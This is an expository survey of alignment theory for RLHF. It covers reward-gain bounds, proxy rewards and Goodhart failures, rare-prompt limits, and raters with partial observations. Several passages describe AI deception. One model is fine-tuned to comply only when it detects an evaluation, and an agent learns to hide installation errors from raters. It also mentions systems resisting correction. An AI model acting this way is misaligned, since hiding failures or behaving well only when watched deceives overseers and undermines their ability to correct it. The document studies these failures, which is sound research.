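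Zeng and colleagues likewise call such training a "recently developed alignment strategy" and give DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the main example. In one reproduction of that model, an answer earns 2 points if it matches the known solution, loses 1.5 if it differs, and loses 2 if it is missing or unreadable. Another point depends on the format. The reward does not use anyone's preferences between responses. In the safety sense of "alignment", this is capability training, which the early safety authors expected to make alignment harder.

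The wider use also changes what counts as a result about alignment. In their chapter on the alignment stage, Gan and colleagues report a finding by Shao and colleagues that even weak or random rewards can markedly improve a model's mathematical reasoning. Shao and colleagues think that training brings out reasoning the model had already learned. This finding about reinforcement learning is an alignment result only in the wider sense, because a random reward carries no information about what anyone wants.

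*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses the word differently, defining the alignment problem as the gap between what people want from a system and the proxy that its training optimizes. The paper points out that this gap can disappear in mathematics. When a model has to prove a clearly stated theorem and a reliable proof checker judges the attempt, passing the test is the same as doing what people want. This case fits the model of Hanneke and colleagues perfectly, but under Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's definition it has no remaining alignment problem.

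Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that not every reward in mathematical training reflects what people want so faithfully, and DeepSeek's experience supports them. According to Zeng and colleagues, the version of the model that DeepSeek trained purely on rule-based rewards had poor language skills and mixed languages in its responses. The rewards were based on verified answers but did not cover how well the model used language, so DeepSeek added demonstrations and preference training in later stages.

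### The most reward that alignment can gain

If alignment means raising the expected reward of a model while keeping it close to a reference model, one can ask how much reward there is to gain. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple published in May, give an exact answer. Let $\pi^\star$ be the policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Then for every prompt

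$$\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\beta\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\Vert\pi^\star)\Big).$$

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which comes first, and the *Jeffreys divergence* is the sum of the two versions. The best possible gain is the penalty weight times the Jeffreys divergence between the old policy and the new one.

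The proof starts from DPO's formula for the reward, $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. The right-hand side averages to $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$ over responses from $\pi^\star$, and to $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\Vert\pi^\star)+\beta\log Z$ over responses from the reference policy. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the $Z$ term and gives the theorem.

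In the three-symbol language of Yang and colleagues, with $\beta=1$, the optimal policy raises the average reward from 0.705 to 1.137. This gain of 0.432 equals the sum of the two divergences, 0.221 and 0.211.

Earlier work had related the gain to the square root of the KL divergence, first as an observed pattern and then as an upper bound. Monteiro Paes and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their theorem disproves this scaling, because the square-root rule is exact when the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation of those rewards is $s$, both divergences equal $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, and the gain is $s^2/\beta=s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The theorem adds a formula that holds for every distribution of rewards.

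Using the formula requires computing the Jeffreys divergence, which depends on the optimal policy, and nobody has that policy before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the gain as a covariance under the reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by a weight $w=e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and these weights average 1 under the reference policy. The gain is therefore $\mathbb E[wr]-\mathbb E[w]\,\mathbb E[r]$, the covariance of the weight and the reward. A developer can estimate it before training by sampling responses from the reference policy and scoring them. About 1,000 responses per prompt are usually enough, though a small $\beta$ requires more.

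The same argument works when training uses a proxy $\tilde r$ and one measures success by the true reward $r^\star$. The change in true reward is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r^\star,\;\frac{e^{\tilde r/\beta}}{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\tilde r/\beta}]}\right).$$

True reward falls whenever this covariance is negative. Suppose that in the three-symbol language the proxy scores the worthless symbol 2 at 2.48 and scores the other two correctly. With $\beta=1$, training raises the average proxy reward from 1.45 to 2.03 and lowers the average true reward from 0.70 to 0.49.

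Training on the proxy reward $\tilde r$ instead of the true reward $r^\star$ multiplies a response's weight by $e^{(\tilde r-r^\star)/\beta}$, before the weights are rescaled to average 1. This factor magnifies errors in the proxy as $\beta$ shrinks. The same exponential makes the KL penalty weak in the analysis by Huang and colleagues.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues put part of the blame for such errors on the Bradley–Terry model. In their example, labelers compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers and refusals only with other refusals. Adding the same number to the score of every helpful answer then doesn't change how well the reward model fits the data. Developers do collect data from separate sources in this way. But the missing comparisons cause the problem, as they did in the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues. If enough comparisons link the two groups, the Bradley–Terry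 model can recover the difference between their scores from how often people choose each response.

A common defense is to train several reward models and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with $n$ models the loss of true reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the loss takes four times as many models. The proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, such as a bias toward confident answers, which the paper leaves to future work. The constant in the bound can also be very large when $\beta$ is small.

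Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested three methods against the theoretical limit: best-of-N with up to 10,000 draws, and the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO. PPO, which was used to train InstructGPT, limits how much each update can change the policy, and GRPO scores each response against others to the same prompt. A model with 7 billion parameters had to respond safely to prompts that invite harmful answers, and a model with 1 billion had to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives the largest gains in reward, using the best of many training runs for each reinforcement-learning algorithm.

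| | Safety | Summarization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |

The near-tie in the first two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the limit is itself estimated from 10,000 responses per prompt. For a very small $\beta$, that estimate is simply the reward of the best response, which is almost what best-of-10,000 measures. Moderate divergences give better evidence, because the estimate of the limit is stable there with far fewer responses and best-of-N still stays close to it. Both reinforcement-learning algorithms fall well short of the limit at these divergences, so better training methods could gain more reward at the same divergence. But best-of-N has to draw many responses every time someone uses the model, about 400 per answer for a divergence of 5.

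The reward in the safety task comes from a model trained on people's judgments about which of two responses is safer. A policy that exploited that model's mistakes would therefore count as a success, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, October 2026) again examines why best-of-N does so well. It says alignment "broadly aims to perturb" a language model so that its outputs stay close in probability to the original ones but have a higher expected reward, for qualities such as fluency, style and avoiding repetition. Yang and colleagues had proved that best-of-N approaches the optimal policy for long responses if the model draws every symbol independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar let each symbol depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, as in a simple language model, and let the reward be a sum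 of contributions from neighboring contexts. For responses of length $m$ and $N=e^{m\delta}$ draws, the KL divergence between best-of-N and the optimal policy, divided by $m$, still goes to zero.

They also show that the two methods agree perfectly on single-symbol responses only if rewards have a maximum $b$ and the shortfall below $b$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $(N-1)\beta$. For example, let a response be a number $y$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with reward $b+(N-1)\beta\log y$. The optimal policy multiplies the uniform density by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is proportional to $y^{N-1}$, and the largest of $N$ uniform draws has density $Ny^{N-1}$, so the two distributions are the same. Perfect agreement is impossible with a real vocabulary, which is finite. But if the model chooses among $d$ equally likely words with rewards of this form, the divergence between the two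 methods shrinks like $1/d^2$. For 10 draws and 1,000 words, it is less than one millionth.

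## What the reward definition leaves out

Most of the theorems described so far limit how much reward a trained policy loses on average, and they share a set of assumptions. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly all of them. It introduces RLHF as a way of aligning language models "with human intent", then assumes that every response has a ground-truth reward that the learner can look up. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and both the features and the weights are bounded in size. The objective is the reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over prompts. With a further assumption about coverage, a policy trained on $n$ prompts falls short of the best one by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of features.

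This theorem represents human intent only as the ground-truth reward. It leaves out all five conditions from the safety literature, each because of an assumption like those above.

| Condition in the safety sense | Assumption that removes it |
| --- | --- |
| What the system pursues has to be right | The reward depends only on the prompt and the response |
| People's signals are only evidence of what they intend | A true reward exists and generates the labels |
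| The system may exceed its overseers | The labeler can judge every response |
| Rare, irreversible failures count most | Losses are bounded and averaged |
| Success must be verifiable | The guarantee is an average over a fixed distribution of prompts |

### A true reward that generates the labels

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a true reward. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as an account of how a ground-truth preference "gets distorted into reported comparative judgments". Because the distortion is random, a theory with a single reward cannot represent labelers who consistently err in the same direction, which is the kind of error that worried safety researchers.

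The assumption also requires that a single reward exist. Suppose a third of labelers rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of labelers then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. No set of scores reproduces these majorities. Given equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry model assigns all three answers the same score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) starts from a weaker assumption, that labels are samples from the preferences of a population, and treats the reward as fitted to them afterward. According to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that a linear reward model fitted to comparisons can also give the higher reward to a response that is worse in every respect.

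Even one person's preferences may not be stable enough to serve as a true reward. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people hold several layers of preference at once, from momentary wants to lasting values, and that these change with age, circumstances and how people are asked. In a well-known experiment, people liked a medical treatment better when they heard its survival rate rather than the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran are mainly concerned that AI systems also change what people want. In the standard formulation, the reward of each response is fixed before training begins, so the objective cannot account for a policy's effect on its users' preferences.

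### An example with three responses

A small example shows what can happen when the labelers' reward differs from what people would want if they understood the consequences. A prompt has three possible responses. A is useless but harmless, and B is helpful. C is a plan that reads better than either but would do enormous damage the labelers cannot foresee, like the plan Taylor and colleagues imagined for multiplying robotic laboratories. The reference policy almost never gives C.

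| | A | B | C | Average rater reward | Average real value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | | |
| Real value | 0 | 1 | −1000 | | |
| Reference policy | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.302 | −0.70 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 0.457 | 0.530 | 0.013 | 0.570 | −12.6 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 0.211 | 0.667 | 0.122 | 1.03 | −121 |

The last two rows use the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta=1$ the products are 0.700, 0.813 and 0.020, and dividing each by their sum, 1.533, gives the probabilities in the table. Training makes C 13 times as likely as before and lowers the average real value from −0.70 to −12.6. It still looks successful by the usual measures, because the average rater reward nearly doubles and the KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.142. Halving $\beta$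 makes C 122 times as likely as under the reference policy.

The optimality theorems still hold in this example, so no other policy scores higher on the objective. The exact formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues for the gain in reward also holds, since with $\beta=1$ the two KL divergences (0.1424 and 0.1251) add up to the gain of 0.2675. The raters may follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the developer may have unlimited data. The example breaks only the assumption that the labeler can judge every response, so the reward that generates the labels is no longer the one that people would endorse. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion from economics: RLHF raises welfare when the objective is stable and matches true quality, but it can amplify the error when the learned reward does not match true quality.

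If the raters correct their score for C to −1000, training with $\beta=1$ almost eliminates C and raises the average real value to 0.54. They don't need to know how bad C is. If they scored it 0, the same as A, its probability would fall to 0.0007 and the average real value would improve to −0.12. Training lowers the average real value only if the raters score C above about 0.63. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that means they choose C over B more than 41 percent of the time. In the example, they choose it 88 percent of the time.

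In practice, a correction would consist of additional comparisons in which B beats C. Bareilles and colleagues prove that, for DPO and several related methods, adding such a comparison with a small weight at a well-behaved minimum of the training loss raises B's score relative to C's. That doesn't guarantee that C becomes rarer, because both responses may gain at the expense of A. If B's probability rose from 0.530 to 0.600 and C's from 0.013 to 0.014, the odds of B over C would rise even though C became more common. When Bareilles and colleagues fine-tuned six Llama models, some training steps lowered the score of the preferred response or raised that of the rejected one. A method that scores each response independently avoids this problem, but it can't use judgments of one response to score another.

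### Responses that labelers cannot judge

Nobody can tell from the labels that anything is wrong. In a hypothetical second world where C really is worth 3, labelers would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so a method that learns only from labels would behave the same way in both worlds. Compared with the best policy in each world, a method that gives C with probability $p$ loses at least $2(1-p)$ where C is good and at least $1001p$ where C is a disaster. For every $p$, one of these losses is at least 1.99, and collecting more comparisons cannot help. A cautious developer could limit the loss to 2 by ruling C out, but would first have to know which response to distrust.

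Early safety researchers expected a system more capable than its overseers to produce responses like C. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* credits Casper and colleagues (2023) with separating the reward-modeling problems that better methods could solve from those they could not. The second group arises because people cannot assess superhuman outputs, or outputs whose effects unfold over a long time.

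The standard objective has no term for the policy's capability relative to the labeler's. Li and colleagues in effect assume a perfect labeler, because their learner receives the ground-truth reward of any response. They prove that with enough sufficiently varied prompts, the training objective has exactly one stationary point in the region they consider, and that point is the true set of weights. A finite dataset can identify the weights exactly because the rewards contain no errors.

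### Bounded and averaged losses

Theorists usually cap the reward, but a cap alone does not exclude disasters, because one can rescale the real values in the example so that C is worth 0, A 0.999 and B 1. Judged by average reward, a policy that always gives the useless answer, A, is then as good as one that gives B 999 times out of 1,000 and C once, since both have a suboptimality gap of 0.001.

A defender of averages can answer that this is correct if C is really a thousand times as bad as B is good, and that anyone who thinks C is worse should use a larger number. The answer is sound as decision theory, but the guarantees become useless when the numbers are large. The bound of Zhu and colleagues contains the factor

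$$\frac1\gamma=2+e^{-M}+e^{M},$$

where $M$ caps the size of any reward, and the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with its square. For $M=3$ the square is about 490. For $M=1000$ it is about $10^{868}$.

The numbers are so large because a labeler who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the worse of two responses about once in 22,000 comparisons if their rewards differ by 10, and practically never if they differ by 1,000. Nobody can tell a bad response from a catastrophic one unless the data contain tens of thousands of comparisons of the same pair. Labelers could instead report how much better one response is, which the framework of Bareilles and colleagues allows. In one version, labelers answer on a scale from −1 to 1, and their average answer is 0.90 for a difference of 10 and 0.999 for a difference of 1,000. This recovers some information about severity if the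 labelers can judge it.

A small shortfall in the KL-penalized objective can also come with a large loss in real value. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, the best achievable value of the objective is 0.427, and the policy that reaches it has an average real value of −0.46. A policy that leaves C at its original probability of 0.001 and otherwise optimizes the objective reaches 0.418, but its average real value is −12.6. A theorem that guarantees a result within 0.01 of the optimum therefore permits both policies.

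In a contextual bandit, every prompt starts afresh, so irreversible harm has no special status. A response that made later correction impossible would count as one bad reward. Zhu and colleagues extend their results to decisions over many steps, where one can represent irreversible harm as a state in which all later rewards are zero. But each episode lasts a fixed number of steps and then a new one begins, so the loss cannot exceed the reward the policy could have received in a single episode.

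### Rare prompts

The theorems also average over prompts, and this limits what they can verify. Suppose that two policies respond identically except to a set $S$ of prompts, and that a prompt falls in $S$ with probability $\delta$. Let the rewards lie in a range of width $R$. Then

$$\big|\mathrm{SubOpt}(\pi)-\mathrm{SubOpt}(\pi')\big|=\Big|\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbf 1_{x\in S}\big(r^\star(x,\pi'(x))-r^\star(x,\pi(x))\big)\Big]\Big|\le\delta R .$$

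The symbol $\mathbf 1_{x\in S}$ equals 1 for prompts in $S$ and 0 for all others. The two policies receive the same reward outside $S$, so those terms cancel. Their rewards differ by at most $R$ inside $S$.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy with a guaranteed gap of 0.01 can therefore still give the worst possible response to one prompt in 100, as long as it is perfect on the rest. To exclude complete failure on one prompt in a million, the guaranteed gap has to be smaller than $10^{-6}$. The bound of Zhu and colleagues falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so this would take on the order of $10^{12}$ comparisons even without the other factors. Including the KL penalty in the measure of success makes rare prompts count a little more, because a policy is penalized for moving toward a response that the reference policy rarely gives. But if the reference probability of the bad response is one in a million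 and $\beta=0.1$, the extra penalty on each such prompt is at most 1.4, and averaging over prompts multiplies that by $\delta$ too.

Random testing has the same weakness. If a policy misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 10,000 random prompts will miss the problem about 37 percent of the time. How often a situation comes up can also change after release. If it accounts for one prompt in a million during training and one in 100 during use, its contribution to the average loss grows by a factor of 10,000. An adversary of the kind Wolf and colleagues describe chooses prompts deliberately instead of drawing them at random.

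Li and colleagues handle unfamiliar prompts by assuming that, for every prompt and response, the training prompts cover all of the features except a remainder that shrinks like $1/n$. A new kind of situation, with an important feature that never varied in the training data, would violate this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for prompts that resemble the training prompts, but safety researchers worried mostly about prompts that don't.

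Huang and colleagues' bounds for choosing among sampled responses hold for each prompt separately, in terms of the proxy's error on that prompt. A rare prompt thus has its own guarantee, but that guarantee is weak if the proxy is poor there. To use the bounds, a developer needs to know the error on each prompt, not just the average. If the squared error averages 0.0001, it could still be 1 on one prompt in 10,000. Huang and colleagues note that developers may be unable to tell at what $N$ overoptimization begins, especially for an individual prompt.

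### Outputs without aims

The reward $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt and the response. Two systems that give the same responses with the same probabilities are therefore the same policy, and every reward function scores them equally. This is true even if one answers honestly because it was trained to value honesty and the other because it has learned that dishonesty gets caught.

The difference matters because the theorems cover only prompts drawn from $\rho$, and a system's aims help predict what it will do elsewhere. If the second system is in a situation where no one can catch it being dishonest, it has no reason to keep answering honestly.

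Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this worry in statistical terms. If systems can respond to signs that they are being evaluated, two systems with different aims can produce identical results in a finite evaluation and behave differently afterward. Good results therefore show only that a system belongs to the group that complies under those conditions. To demonstrate that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply whenever the prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation. Because the model was deliberately trained to do this, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such systems. Behavioral tests are still useful for finding concrete failures.

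In the notation of the rare-prompt argument, $S$ would be the set of prompts without signs of evaluation. If $\rho$ contains only evaluation prompts, then $\delta=0$ and the two systems have the same suboptimality gap. A theorist could include unobserved situations in $\rho$ and define a reward for them, so the theory can describe bad behavior in those situations. But it has no variable for the system's aims, which would let someone anticipate that behavior.

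### The case for idealization

A theorist could accept all of this and still not consider it a criticism. Theories begin with idealized cases, and it was reasonable for early models of gases to treat molecules as points. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that steam engines came before thermodynamics, which later explained much more than the efficiency of engines. RLHF also came before its theory. It was reasonable to begin by asking when the method achieves its own objective, since a method that failed at that would be unlikely to achieve anything more ambitious.

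The simplifications have also proved useful. Zhu and colleagues worked out pessimism for a linear reward, and later theorists found a version for neural networks. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) argues that abstract frameworks have repeatedly brought clarity and practical benefits to machine learning. It also makes the modest and probably correct claim that theoretical understanding is necessary, though not sufficient, for deploying AI safely.

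The assumptions are also stated openly, in numbered statements and limitations sections, so a careful reader can see what the theorems cover. Li and colleagues warn that applying their guarantees in safety-critical areas without accounting for errors in the model could lead people to underestimate alignment errors. Their main concern is nonlinear human preferences, but the warning applies more widely.

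Some theorists have modeled the gap between the signal and the target. The theory of Huang and colleagues has two rewards, so it can represent the three-response example in full, with the raters' scores as the proxy and the real values as the true reward. The proxy is exactly right about A and B but wrong about C by 1,003 points, the entire range of the two rewards. Since C makes up one response in 1,000, the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{0.001}$ of the range, or about 3.2 percent. For this error, their chi-squared method gives a penalty weight of about 17 in the units of the example. The resulting policy differs little from the reference policy, and the average real value falls only from −0.70 to −0.84.

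The chi-squared penalty does better even when it optimizes the reward harder. Suppose a developer wants an average rater reward of 0.736. Reaching it means giving C a probability of 3.8 percent under the KL penalty, but only 0.6 percent under the chi-squared penalty. The real value still falls, to about −37 under KL and −5.7 under chi-squared, but the theory exposes a real weakness in standard practice, and the chi-squared penalty reduces it.

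The method requires knowing the size of the error. Hanneke and colleagues observe that theoretical work on selecting responses usually leaves that error as a term in the bound and does not analyze how well one can learn the true reward. In the example, a developer who checked 1,000 random responses would have about a 37 percent chance of missing C and concluding that the proxy was perfect. Even if C turned up, someone would have to recognize it as a disaster, and by assumption the raters cannot. Theory with two rewards therefore covers part of the second condition, that signals are only evidence of what people intend. It can describe a labeler who misjudges a response and limit the damage if the size of the mistake is known, but it does not explain how to find the mistake.

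An idealized model can also work well for one purpose and badly for another. Ravichandran's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), distinguishes theoretical models of social problems that reproduce a phenomenon, explain it or suggest an intervention. The theory of RLHF explains overoptimization well, which is a good reason to keep the simplifications that made the explanation possible. Recommending a training method for a system that could do irreversible harm requires more, because the recommendation depends on the cases the model leaves out. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), a position paper, makes the general point that idealized theory gives precise statements under explicit assumptions, but no one knows whether it is valid outside them until someone tests it.

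### Simplifications and limits of the definition

Many of the omissions are simplifications that a theorist could remove, and "aligned" would still mean that a policy earns a high reward. Rewards need not be linear or features fixed. A guarantee can apply to each prompt separately, as Huang and colleagues show, and a theorist who cares about rare failures can bound the worst loss over prompts instead of the average. Decisions can extend over many steps. These changes make the proofs harder and the bounds weaker.

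Other omissions come from the definition itself, so a stronger theorem of the same kind would not fix them. If being aligned means earning a high expected reward, then a policy that earns it is aligned whatever goal it pursues, and better estimates of the reward will not change that. A definition with a single reward also leaves no way to state that the labelers are consistently wrong.

The reward definition only partly covers the possibility that a system exceeds its overseers. A theorist can add a second reward that the labelers don't see, but the labels are the same whether C is worth 3 or −1000 under that reward. A method therefore has to learn about the second reward from another source.

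## Theory that kept the harder parts of the safety problem

Some theorists modeled the harder cases, using the same probability, optimization and game theory as the work on RLHF. Their theorems cover proxies that leave out things people value, raters who see too little, and systems with aims of their own. Theorists therefore did not have to drop these problems to use this mathematics, although most of the results need strong assumptions.

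### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by $L$ attributes that a person values. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ increases in every attribute. The person's utility $U$ also increases in every attribute. A robot receives a proxy for $U$ that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

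If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there, because otherwise the robot could lower one of them further and spend the freed resources on something the proxy rewards. The main theorem assumes that, for every number $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ is bounded. Under that assumption, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, as long as the missing attributes can fall far enough.

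In an example with two attributes, utility is $U=s_1+s_2$ and the constraint function is $C=e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}-2$, so the best feasible state is $(0,0)$. A robot rewarded only for $s_1$ cannot raise it above $\log 2$ (about 0.69), but it gets closer to that limit by lowering $s_2$. If $s_2$ can fall to −10, utility ends at about −9.3, and if it can fall to −1,000, utility ends at about −999.3. The boundedness condition excludes cases where attributes trade at a constant rate, such as $C=s_1+s_2$, because the robot could then keep shifting resources forever without lowering utility.

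This model keeps the distinction between the signal and what people intend, and it places no limit on the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that it helps if the robot holds fixed the attributes the proxy omits, or if the person keeps replacing the proxy with one that includes whatever matters most at the moment. The second remedy works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly relative to how fast the person reacts, and does not interfere with the replacements. Soares and Fallenstein had expected capable systems to resist that kind of correction.

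*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which catastrophic proxies still exist. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of a failure that needs many time steps, so a contextual bandit, which has one response per prompt, cannot represent it. An agent can reach a goal with a very large reward, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives even a small reward for an intermediate step toward the goal, the agent earns more on average by staying at that step forever.

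### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

The KL penalty in RLHF is supposed to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, the true reward plus an error, and show that the penalty's usefulness depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

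$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0 .$$

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$ some policy has an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\varepsilon$. If the true reward is light-tailed, the average true reward of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

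The construction moves a sliver of probability to absurdly overrated responses. Suppose that the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. The reference policy then makes an error above one million once in $10^{18}$ responses. A policy that does so once in 100,000 responses gains about 15 points of average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. If the chance fell like $e^{-t}$ instead, the same move would gain 10 points and cost a divergence of about 10. (The chi-squared penalty of Huang and colleagues would block the move as long as the errors have finite variance.)

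With light tails the result is much happier. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless seen true reward fall, and Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and true reward explains it. They give an example in which $V$ is standard normal and the errors average zero at every value of $V$, but only responses with $V$ between −1 and 1 have any error. The highest proxy scores then come from mediocre responses that the proxy overrates. Raising the threshold for acceptance brings the average true reward toward 1, not infinity. (Their footnote puts the limit at 0, but among the overrated responses a high threshold favors those with $V$ near 1.)

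Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs that the larger model would overrate. A policy that produced the best of these inputs 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, a very small gain for a divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it doesn't rule out worse ones. The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist near the reference policy, and training may well find other policies.

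Most theory that uses "alignment" in the reward sense rules out this failure by capping the reward. This is legitimate when the developer controls the reward, but a cap can distort the goal. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards has no reason to consider how far a loss exceeds the cap.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to keep it from causing a catastrophe. The true reward $r^\star$ scores outcomes between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy reward $\hat r$ in advance. The agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

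They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the environment or the reward is useless and mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. Its value is $V_0$. A capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward rearranges the world to suit it, and its value $\overline V$ is close to zero, which is much worse than $V_0$. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. If the agent's performance is to reach the threshold, then

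$$I(r^\star;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac1p\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\Vert\,\mathrm{Bern}\big(\overline V+\tfrac12\overline\sigma\big)\Big).$$

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, and $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes an arbitrary one. The KL term grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. $p$ is the best chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes are possible, so has to describe roughly $1/p$ safe ones before one turns out to be attainable.

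With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2=0.001$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. A choice between two given responses conveys at most one bit, so a designer who relied on comparisons alone would need at least 4 million of them. A large company could collect that many. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive based on guesses that don't follow from the theorem: that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

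The theorem also makes a drastic assumption about human preferences, that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one outcome is terrible therefore gives no information about a nearly identical one. An extension lets rewards be constant within known clusters of outcomes and independent between them, but this helps only if the clusters are much easier to reach than single outcomes. It is an open question how much of the bound would hold under realistic generalization.

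Still, the model includes outcomes far worse than doing nothing and danger that comes from competence, both of which the reward definition leaves out. It also makes the purpose of the KL penalty clearer. Marklund and colleagues prove that even when a proxy may carry only a few bits, some proxy beats $V_0$ if a strong enough KL penalty keeps the agent near the harmless policies. They would prefer that the agent keep learning what people want while it acts, but their theorems don't cover that case.

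### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who judge an AI agent often see only a summary or log of what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from such people. In their model, a rater who sees an observation forms a belief about what happened and scores the observation by its expected value under that belief. The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to these expected values. Standard RLHF therefore learns how good events look, and it favors the policy that maximizes the average apparent value, $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$, instead of the true value $J$.

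Their running example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. The following numbers are made up to show the mechanism. The installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 3, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2, and not trying 0. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 percent chance that it didn't try, so the rater gives an empty log an expected value of −0.2.

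| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install and log errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Don't install | 0 | −0.2 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, and collecting more comparisons only makes this outcome more certain. The agent stops hiding errors only if raters think a hidden failure is more likely than not.

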